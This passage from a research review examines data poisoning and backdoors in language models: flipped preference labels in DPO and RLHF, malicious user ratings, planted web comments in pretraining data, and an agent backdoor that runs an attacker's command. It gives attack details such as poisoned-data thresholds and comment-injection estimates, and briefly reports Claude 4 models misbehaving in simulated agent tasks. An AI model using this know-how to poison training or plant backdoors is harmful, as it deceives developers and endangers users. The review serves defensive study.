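DPO trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so it should be far easier to poison than PPO if PPO's two stages are the main protection. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using the same Anthropic comparisons and three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they chose the poisoned comparisons at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data to backdoor DPO, about as much as for PPO. The two methods also gave similar results when compared directly at 10%.

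The two-stage explanation doesn't easily account for this. A better candidate is the difference between judging answers and writing them, which exists in DPO too. DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, but both can remain very improbable. If their probabilities are one in a billion and one in ten billion, the model has learned the preference but will almost never write either answer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a gap of this kind. With 10% poisoned comparisons, the models learned the planted preference on nearly all the training pairs, but it carried over only partly to the answers they generated.

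Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the choice of comparisons can matter as much as their number. They used a copy of the model, trained on clean data, to find the labels that would do the most damage if flipped. In Llama 2, flipping about 210 comparisons chosen this way (0.5%) did about as much harm as flipping 1,700 chosen at random (4%). GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 3.42 and 3.43 out of 5, respectively. In the other two models, however, 0.5% chosen this way had a much smaller effect than 4% chosen at random. The most damaging comparisons also differed between models, and an ordinary annotator could neither compute them nor choose which comparisons to judge.

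The attack was far harder without a trigger. Even when the team chose the comparisons carefully, they had to flip 25% of the dataset to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. A trigger sets the poisoned prompts apart, so without one the flipped labels contradict thousands of honest judgements about the same kind of prompt.

*PoisonBench* covers the widest range of models, 22, and its main experiments also use DPO. One test used poisoned data to try to make models mention a particular brand or political topic when the trigger was present. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points across models, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. Changing only the trigger moved the result for one 8-billion-parameter model from 5 points to 97. The poisoned share therefore predicts very little about the poison's effect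 unless the model and the trigger are also known.

The benchmark also varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For one brand and that same model, the fit is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoned share. *PoisonBench* concludes from such fits that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but this equation implies the opposite. At $r=0.0001$, the frequency rises by only 1.4% of its starting value, which is itself about 0.06%. At $r=0.05$, it reaches nearly 80%. Almost all of the effect comes at the upper end of the range. The dataset was again fixed, so the same curve could equally describe the number of poisoned comparisons.

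Changing the training objective helped only a little. In another *PoisonBench* test, of how far the trigger lowered answer quality, the average drop was 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with the most resistant of four alternatives. The drop was 28.6 points with a version of DPO designed for data with random labelling mistakes, whereas poisoned labels are all wrong in the same direction.

Evidence on whether DPO is more vulnerable than RLHF is mixed. Dutta and colleagues found DPO slightly easier to poison at a 1% poisoning rate. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) suggests on theoretical grounds that DPO can be harder to poison when the attacker wants behaviour very different from the starting model's.

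### Count or share

None of these preference-label experiments held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones. Rando and Tramèr's threshold can be stated as either 5% of comparisons or 2,130 comparisons, so their study neither confirms nor refutes Souly and colleagues' claim that a near-constant number is enough.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues derive bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add, and these depend on the size of the existing dataset. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the bounds show that the number must grow linearly with the dataset, which would support bounding an attacker's influence by share of the data. But this may not apply to backdoors, because the attacker in that analysis wants to impose a complete policy, which generally requires overriding the clean data. A backdoor can leave what the model learns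 from the clean data intact.

A small calculation in the same kind of model illustrates the difference. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and training minimises the total loss plus $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Plentiful clean comparisons have fixed the weight on harmfulness at $-2$. A separate feature, "harmful answer to a triggered prompt", occurs only in the $k$ poisoned comparisons. For harmful answers to win by 2 points when the trigger is present, its weight $w$ must reach 4. Training settles there when

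$$k\,\sigma(-2)=\lambda w=4\lambda.$$

Since $\sigma(-2)$ is about 0.12, this takes about 34 comparisons if $\lambda=1$, whether there are ten thousand clean comparisons or ten million. Without the trigger, the poison would have to move the harmfulness weight against all the clean data, so the number needed, $k$, would grow with the dataset. If the developer minimises the average loss and keeps the same penalty, $k$ also grows with the dataset for the backdoor.

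The closest experiment so far uses reinforcement learning without annotators. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a fixed rule supplies the reward, for example by checking the final answer to a maths problem. They kept the number of poisoned items at 200 and varied the amount of clean data, and the attack worked about equally well throughout. One 7-billion-parameter model complied with 66.5% of triggered harmful requests in at least one of eight attempts when trained on the poisoned items alone, and with 67.1% when about 8,000 clean maths problems were added.

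That is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not in itself make the poisoned share of the data determine whether an attack works. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because there was no reward model to corrupt and the clean items were maths, science and coding problems unrelated to refusing harmful requests. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, the clean comparisons consistently favour the less harmful answer. Guo and colleagues found RLHF the hardest of three training methods to backdoor, but they compared the methods using only poisoned data, so their result cannot show how clean comparisons would affect a backdoor.

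Recent work on preference labels mostly addresses other questions. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker can sometimes produce the same reward model with fewer flipped labels, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training that tolerates a limited number of flipped labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) mainly studies what ordinary users can do with rating buttons, and its DPO test used only one poisoning level, 10% of 2,000 pairs.

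The missing experiment, which would be expensive to run, would keep Rando and Tramèr's 2,130 poisoned comparisons and enlarge the dataset tenfold by adding honest judgements of harmful requests. If the backdoor depends on the share of poisoned comparisons, the attacker should then need about 21,300 of them to plant it. If it depends on their number, the original 2,130 should still be enough.

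## One user's ratings and what they changed

*LLM Hypnosis*, first released in 2025 by researchers mostly at MIT, ran a small version of that experiment on the ratings that ordinary users give a chatbot's answers. It tested whether one user could change what a model tells everyone else. Like the annotators who planted backdoors, these users can't write the answers and can only type prompts and press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But anyone with an account can rate answers, whereas developers choose their annotators.

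### How a rating can carry over to a plain question

A user can only approve an answer that the model has given, and a model won't normally generate a claim that an invented animal exists. The attacker in the study therefore used prompts that steered the model towards the false answer, then approved it. With these prompts, the study's two models, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5 (both with about 7 billion parameters), gave the false answer in 68% and 47% of attempts, and the much stronger GPT-5 did so in 43%.

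These ratings could also affect users who asked a plain question, although the model might have learned to give the false answer only after a steering prompt. Training makes an approved answer more probable by adjusting parameters that the model also uses for other prompts, so the more a plain question has in common with the rated conversation, the more of the change should carry over. The attack worked better when the rated prompts also included the plain question, which fits this account.

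The team trained on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They mainly used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single approved or disapproved answers instead of pairs. The attacker approved false answers and disapproved of correct ones. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 training items were poisoned.

In the multiple-choice test, the model had to choose which of two statements, one false and one correct, was right. In the open-ended test, it answered in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the planted content.

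| Planted behaviour | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that an invented animal exists | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Almost no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The poisoning hardly changed the model's score on a general knowledge test, so a developer who relied on such tests would have noticed nothing.

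The 51% for the invented animal is close to chance, because there were only two options. The attack may have done little more than remove the model's confidence in the correct answer, which the attacker had been voting down. The 65%, from the version that included the plain question, is better evidence that the model had come to favour the false claim.

The financial news started from a higher baseline because small models often give unreliable answers to vague questions about markets. A high baseline probably makes a high final score easier to reach, although the team thinks it makes the test conservative. The odds of choosing the false statement rose about eightfold for the news, compared with 20- to 35-fold for the animal.

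### Why open-ended answers changed so little

For the two kinds of false fact, the team tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 items with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. When asked open-ended questions, the model reverted to its earlier answers, even with 2,000 poisoned items in 5,000. The false facts appeared in 16% of answers only in a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them poisoned. A real service is unlikely to receive as many malicious ratings as honest ones.

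Part of the reason is the gap between judging an answer and writing one, which also limited the DPO backdoors. A multiple-choice question supplies the false claim, but in an open-ended answer the model has to produce it from among everything else it could write. Moving from 5% to 65% in a two-way choice multiplies the odds by about 35. If the model would have written the false claim once in a million answers, the same increase would raise that to only about 35 in a million.

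The two DPO models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* learned the planted preference for negative comments about AI almost perfectly, but they made such comments in only 7% and 30% of their answers to new prompts, up from 1%.

The form of the test cannot be the whole explanation, however. When the MIT team put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do, the model chose the planted claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can evidently teach a model to state a false fact, but the effect mostly failed to transfer from steered conversations to plain questions. The open-ended experiments also used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, which may account for some of the gap.

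Insecure code was the exception, and the most worrying result. The team suggests that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows. Code that skips the security check is a familiar shortcut that still does what the user asked. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplified planted behaviour that the assistant already showed some of the time, which fits this explanation.

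With DPO, the effects were small, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase, but either way it is far below the rise of 46 to 60 percentage points with KTO. The paper calls the two methods comparable, which seems an overstatement. The DPO result shows that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but the gap suggests that the choice of training method matters a great deal.

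### Whether ordinary feedback could cancel the poison

The team used the financial news to test dilution. They mixed 100 poisoned items with 10,000 clean ones, which halved the number of poisoned items in the standard set-up and cut their share from 10% to 1%. The model still chose the false statement in 73% of multiple-choice trials, a rise of 39 points. The rise in the standard set-up was 47 points, so if the effect were proportional to share, it would have shrunk to about 5.

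*LLM Hypnosis* attributes the effect to the poisoned items all pushing the model in the same direction, while clean feedback is "largely orthogonal" (at right angles) to that direction. Training on clean items therefore changes the model but does little to reverse the poisoning.

The training procedure makes this plausible. The model went through the data once, in batches of 33 items, so a poisoned item contributed one thirty-third of its batch's update whether the dataset had 2,000 items or 10,000. Extra clean items added updates without shrinking those from batches that contained poison, so they could weaken the planted claim only if their own updates counteracted it.

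The explanation remains a hypothesis, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on the word "largely". Suppose each poisoned item moves the model a distance $b$ towards the planted claim and each clean item moves it back by an average of $c$. With $k$ poisoned and $n$ clean items, the net movement is

$$kb-nc.$$

If $c$ is zero, no amount of clean feedback helps. If $c$ is a thousandth of $b$, then 100,000 clean items cancel 100 poisoned ones. The experiment had 100 clean items for every poisoned one and a large effect from the poisoning remained, so $c$ must be well below a hundredth of $b$. Clean feedback could still have an effect that is too small to see among 10,000 items but decisive among 10 million. Real training isn't this linear, but the same caution applies to any extrapolation from a dataset of this size.

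The clean feedback was also general-purpose and unlikely to contain much about the planted claims. In a popular chatbot, many people would ask about a major stock index. Some would reject a false report of a crash, and their ratings would counteract the poison. Hardly anyone would ask about an animal that does not exist, so few ratings would counteract an attacker's claims about it. As with the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, it is still unknown how clean data about the same question as the poison would affect the result.

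### Nine corrections to a code generator

The attack in an earlier study needed far fewer poisoned items, but the attacker had more control. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) examined programming assistants that learn from users' corrections to their suggestions. A user who corrects code writes part of the training text, which a user who only rates answers cannot do.

The team built a local system around a code model with 350 million parameters and used open-source code in place of user feedback. They trained the model on five successive batches and poisoned the last. With 9 poisoned samples out of 85,082, three backdoors had attack success rates of 68.6%, 28.7% and 20.5%. With about 85 poisoned samples, or 0.1%, all three reached at least 94%.

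Sun and colleagues interpret these results as showing that an attack needs a certain share of the training data. They estimate that about 10 malicious accounts could manipulate a system with 100,000 users who share their data, if each account supplied as much feedback as an ordinary one. But the dataset size was fixed, so the requirement could equally be a count of nine, regardless of dataset size. In that case one account might be enough, and a larger user base would offer no protection.

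When the team poisoned only the first batch, again at 0.01%, the backdoors' success rate fell to zero after one or two rounds of clean training. At 1%, two of the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean rounds, while the third had dropped to 31%. The third probably had the most ordinary trigger, a line that many programmers write. The clean code may therefore have contained the trigger followed by normal code, which would be the kind of contrary evidence that the financial news test lacked. The backdoors also differed in other ways, so this explanation is tentative. Poisoning the fifth batch as well restored all the backdoors.

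### How deployed systems screen ratings

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a developer could filter out the poison. The malicious samples passed rules based on features such as line length and correct grammar because they were well-formed code. Three published detection methods did no better. For one backdoor, with 1% of the data poisoned, one of these methods flagged 43.7% of the poisoned samples and 45.1% of the clean ones, so it worked about as well as discarding samples at random.

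Companies say little in public about how they screen ratings, but Meta has given one of the fuller accounts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to an answer. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They did no major filtering of the reactions and kept adversarial examples in the data. They had tried a light filter to stop the reward model from penalising proper refusals, but it helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward instead.

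A single user probably has much less influence here than in the KTO experiments. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the poison would have to get through both a reward model and reinforcement learning. The heart score also had a weight of only 0.1 or 0.3, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

Other features of the design help an attacker. Users attach hearts to about 0.1% of messages, but the team raised the share of hearted messages in the reward model's training data to 10%, so each heart counted roughly a hundred times as much as it would have in raw traffic. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

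Users were twice as likely to attach a heart to a message containing "bye" as to an average message. With the higher weight on hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. This is evidence that training can exaggerate a weak signal, but not that one person could create such a signal, because many users produced this one together.

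OpenAI had a similar problem when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists this signal among the changes that may have made the model too eager to please. The company describes checks before release, including automated evaluations, expert testing and trials with a small number of users, but does not mention screening the people who rate answers. These checks failed to stop a change in tone that OpenAI recognised within days of release, and they would be even less likely to catch one false claim about an obscure subject.

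In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. They mention large training batches and tests before each release, but no checks on individual users. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it would train models on interaction data from individual Copilot plans starting 24 April 2026, unless users opted out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* lists feedback among the data.

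Copilot's inline suggestions have a stronger filter than the chatbots' ratings appear to. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model checks the training examples against 14 criteria, including correctness, and a language model also grades the answers during reinforcement learning. Data on which earlier suggestions developers accepted or rejected helps evaluate new versions, so a user who accepts bad code does not directly reward the model for writing it. A filter like this might catch insecure code, but a plausible false fact would be harder to catch because the judging model may have no way to check it.

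Published research pipelines for learning from conversations mostly filter for quality. *WildReward* (2026) treats users' complaints about correct refusals as noise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has a model judge whether one user's feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. This filters out feedback that reflects personal taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan, but a false claim presented as a factual correction looks like feedback that should apply to everyone.

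A filter in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) comes closer to limiting one person's influence. It drops users with more than 100 conversations, because such accounts often belong to automated programs. This would also exclude someone who submitted 200 poisoned ratings in separate conversations from one account, but not someone who spread them across three accounts. Sun and colleagues propose judging feedback by how trustworthy the user is, for example by comparing it with feedback from verified accounts. They expect attackers could get around this by buying or borrowing normal users' accounts, but at a higher cost.

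## Whether planted web text reaches a model and survives later training

Web text reaches a model less directly than ratings, which go straight to the company that collects them. In the pretraining experiments described so far, researchers put poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker's text would have to appear on pages that a developer collects, pass the developer's filters, and still affect the model after post-training. Two studies from 2026 measured parts of this process.

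### From a web page to the training data

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a model's pretraining data through Wikipedia alone. They cited an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia as it appears in training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they used, so an attacker could control up to 0.27% of that dataset. Wikipedia's share is much smaller in some newer datasets. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a dataset built by the developers of the open Olmo 3 models, so altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect only about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents.

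Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comment sections instead, because they exist on a huge variety of sites. They estimated the chance that an attempt to leave a comment on a random web page ends with that comment in the training data:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{text is extracted})\times P(\text{page passes the filters}).$$

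Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The team searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the documents in Dolma 3, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they then replaced existing comments with short planted texts in archived copies. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted texts.

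Filtering removed far more. Rules about features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of those that remained, leaving 5.5%. The overall rate is $0.034\times0.719\times0.055$, or about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages.

The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, because about 97% of those pages have no comments. Automated software could easily post that many.

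However, in a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts. Archived copies also don't show whether a moderator or spam filter would delete a comment before anyone collected the page. The estimate is for a single filtering pipeline, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

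A comment's content had little effect on whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Having a language model revise planted comments over several rounds to improve their chances did not significantly increase survival. The filters evaluate whole pages, and one short comment hardly changes a page. An attacker therefore has little control over which comments get through, but the filters don't really check for poison either.

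A bigger problem with the calculation is that it counts a comment as a document. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments. If the number of tokens matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need to get about 8,400 comments into the corpus, which would take attempts on more than 6 million pages. Nobody has tested whether 250 brief comments could plant a backdoor.

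The same issue affects Graf and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia. They point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. Reaching that share would require an attempt to plant text on every page in the archive, and the comparison counts a page with one planted comment as equal to a complete Wikipedia article.

Anyone can pay to place advertisements on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page. When the team loaded 10,000 pages as a browser would, most slots filled, but usually with separate embedded pages whose contents the crawler could not read as text. About 6% contained readable text, none of it written by advertisers.

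Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one product or organisation was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters survived in 1.2%, and a trigger string attached to a harmful request survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content usually remained. Rewriting therefore appears to defend well against backdoors that depend on odd strings but poorly against false claims in ordinary English.

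Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. This would address the problem more directly than capping the text taken from each website, because an attacker could spread comments over thousands of sites.

### A planted preference that mostly faded

Researchers already disagreed before these studies about whether post-training would remove a planted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that safety training did not reliably remove them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these backdoors persisted even through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. That training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

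As Zhang and colleagues note, however, Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot do that. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, the results depended on the behaviour they were trying to plant. After post-training, some models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, but a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety.

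The attack may have failed because the models lacked the ability to carry it out, rather than because of safety training. The trigger still changed the models' answers, which often became incoherent, and the researchers suspected that the models had too little pretraining to answer a harmful request coherently.

Graf and colleagues studied a preference with no trigger, the kind of poison that had survived rewriting. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing question-and-answer passages that favoured one company over a competitor. They used three pairs of companies and trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data.

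The team measured the bias by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two answers that differed only in which company they favoured. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model preferred the planted answer than an unpoisoned model of the same size did. The percentages in the headings are the poisoned share of the training tokens.

| Model size | 0.1%, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after | 0.001%, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after |
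|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the bias before fine-tuning was about the same at every model size. After fine-tuning, it was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, and fell as low as 0.9 in between. Each score comes from only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times more poison barely changed the bias that remained after fine-tuning.

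Because larger models were trained on more text, a fixed share meant more poisoned tokens, from about 2.6 million at 65 million parameters to 52 million at 1.3 billion. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to hold the number of poisoned items fixed while the corpus grew, but comparing the 65-million-parameter model with the 709-million-parameter model trained with a tenth of the poisoned share comes close.

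| Model and poisoned share | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Bias before fine-tuning | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M, 0.01% | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709M, 0.001% | 28.4 billion | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65M, 0.1% | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709M, 0.01% | 28.4 billion | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before fine-tuning, an elevenfold increase in training text hardly weakened the effect of a nearly constant amount of poison. This fits the results of the 250-document experiments and extends them to a behaviour without a trigger. It also shares their weakness, which is that the model grew along with the corpus. After fine-tuning, the larger model retained much less of the bias in both comparisons.

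The style of the planted text also affected how much bias remained after fine-tuning. The results above are for passages formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Plain prose without speaker labels, the closest match to a real comment, produced a similar bias before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, with 0.1% poison, a bias of 9.0 points remained in the smallest model but effectively none in the two largest (0.1 and −0.3 points).

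Some of this decline in bias may come from a change in test format rather than from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the team tested each model in the same format as its poison. Afterwards, they used the fine-tuned chatbot's format, which did not appear in the poison.

### A planted command that survived

Hu and colleagues found much stronger persistence for a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. This result comes from their main experiments, which used 0.1% poison in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Their runs with 250 poisoned documents all failed. Their post-training was more extensive than Graf and colleagues', with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 clean examples, nearly half of them about command-line work, followed by DPO on safety comparisons and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

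The team used two types of trigger, a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads and ordinary-looking text that could occur naturally in a user's own request. The table shows results at the end of post-training, as the percentage of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. Each figure is the mean of three runs, with the range in brackets.

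| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6%) |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) |

Counting success over 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single use of the agent. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model issued the command in 50.9% of individual attempts, compared with 0.7% for the smallest, an even steeper increase with model size than over 32 attempts. The largest model's rate is still very high for a harmful action that clean training was supposed to prevent. With the rare string, the largest model issued the command in 1.8% of attempts.

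The backdoor was often hard to detect before post-training. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on an average of 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain the increase by noting that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, which let it act on what it had learned from the poison. DPO and reinforcement learning then barely changed the success rate, which was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

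The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks, so these tests did not reveal the attack. Unpoisoned models never issued the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% is probably weaker evidence about triggers than it appears, because the team tested the two types on different kinds of request. Prompts with the ordinary-text trigger asked for help setting up software or machines, where running a setup script is a plausible response. Prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the team had excluded requests to download or install anything, so fetching and running a script would have been a stranger response.

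The controls do not rule out that the model partly learned to respond to setup requests in general, rather than only to the ordinary-text trigger. Hu and colleagues tested poisoned models on standard command-line tasks and on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed, and the attacker's command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. They report no equivalent test on the setup requests without the ordinary-text trigger. The trigger worked equally well with wording that had not appeared in the poison, which they take as evidence that the model learned a general pattern. But a model that responded partly to setup requests in general would produce the same result.

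The form of the poisoned documents had an even larger effect than the trigger. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in example conversations, while others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. In the largest model, statements reached 92.7% with the ordinary-text trigger, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out, which is a problem for defenders.

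Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which later chat training can overwrite, while a statement teaches it something closer to a fact. Clean training may show the agent how to use its tools without contradicting the statement. They did not test this explanation.

The team also tested the rare-string trigger in the largest model with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, the final success rate was 1.4%, compared with 0% on the same tasks without the trigger. This came from a single run, and the run with 50,000 documents had a lower rate, 0.8%, so neither number is precise. In individual attempts, the 2,500-document model issued the command only 0.07% of the time. A trace of the behaviour seems to have survived, but it is so faint that it would be of limited use to most attackers.

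The corpus stayed at 100 billion tokens in both these lower-dose runs and the main experiments, so the results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. The few supplementary runs with growing corpora were too erratic to separate the two.

### Why larger models kept one behaviour and lost the other

The two studies seem to conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues' planted preference faded as models grew, while Hu and colleagues' planted command became more reliable. The model sizes they cover overlap only between about 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues' two models in that range had biases of 0.9 and 2.6 points, which does not support a continuing decline. Persistence might fall with size among very small models and rise among larger ones, but neither study can show this.

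Differences in the amount of poison cannot explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest and still ended up less biased. Hu and colleagues trained every model size on the same data, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Training the small models on so much more data relative to their size may have made them worse at retaining a rare association, though the team did not vary this ratio separately from model size.

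A more promising explanation is that the planted behaviours differed in kind. Clean chat data about products, or about giving balanced answers, could counteract a preference for one company, but clean post-training data probably contained nothing that contradicted the backdoor. This would explain why the command survived better overall. It would explain the trends with model size only if larger models are also better at keeping a rare association, as Hu and colleagues hypothesise, and perhaps better at learning from fine-tuning to give balanced answers. Neither study tested these assumptions.

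Zhang and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether the lack of a trigger alone explains the fading. They planted the same kind of preference at the same 0.1% share, in models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. The preference survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no clear relationship to model size. Their post-training data differed from Graf and colleagues', so the choice of post-training data may matter more than the planted behaviour.

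Document form is a weaker explanation. Graf and colleagues' passages resembled demonstrations, which also performed badly for Hu and colleagues. But with the ordinary-text trigger, even demonstrations did slightly better as model size increased, rising from 0.0% to 0.3% and then 3.2%. Form had a large effect on the strength of the attack, but there is no sign that it reversed the trend with model size.

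The documents also differed in variety. Hu and colleagues generated theirs from thousands of topics and dozens of styles, whereas Graf and colleagues used 40 short passages for each pair of companies. Filling 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have required repeating each passage roughly 26,000 times. Larger models might have learned those passages too narrowly for the preference to carry over to a chatbot. However, before fine-tuning, the larger models were as biased on new questions as the smaller ones, at least when the questions used the same format as the poison.

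*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the content of post-training matters. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, larger than any in the other two 2026 studies, and added synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and contained no trigger. They then put all the models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on data from the same family that Graf and colleagues used. They tested the models on scenarios that offered a choice between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one.

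Documents about well-behaved AI had a lasting effect. After post-training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, a model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without them. A large model can evidently retain a general tendency from pretraining. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but afterwards that model did better than the one without added documents. When the team added such documents only late in pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

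Post-training may remove tendencies it opposes and leave the rest alone, but that would explain only some of the results. Tice and colleagues note that their safety data mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not the power-seeking and deception in their test scenarios. This helps explain why post-training added little to the effect of the good documents. The explanation doesn't account for the model trained on text about bad behaviour, which ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a behaviour easier for later training to target, but this is untested.

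Anthropic reached a related conclusion on its Alignment Science blog about its Claude 4 models, which had misbehaved in simulated tasks where they acted as agents. The company now thinks this happened largely because most of the relevant post-training was ordinary chat without tool use, so the models fell back on tendencies from pretraining. Hu and colleagues' result is more troubling, since their post-training included plenty of command-line work and lacked only the cases with a trigger.

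Researchers could separate these explanations by planting a preference and a triggered command in the same models, using both statements and demonstrations for each, and varying the post-training data, but no published study has done this.

### Removing what a model has already learned

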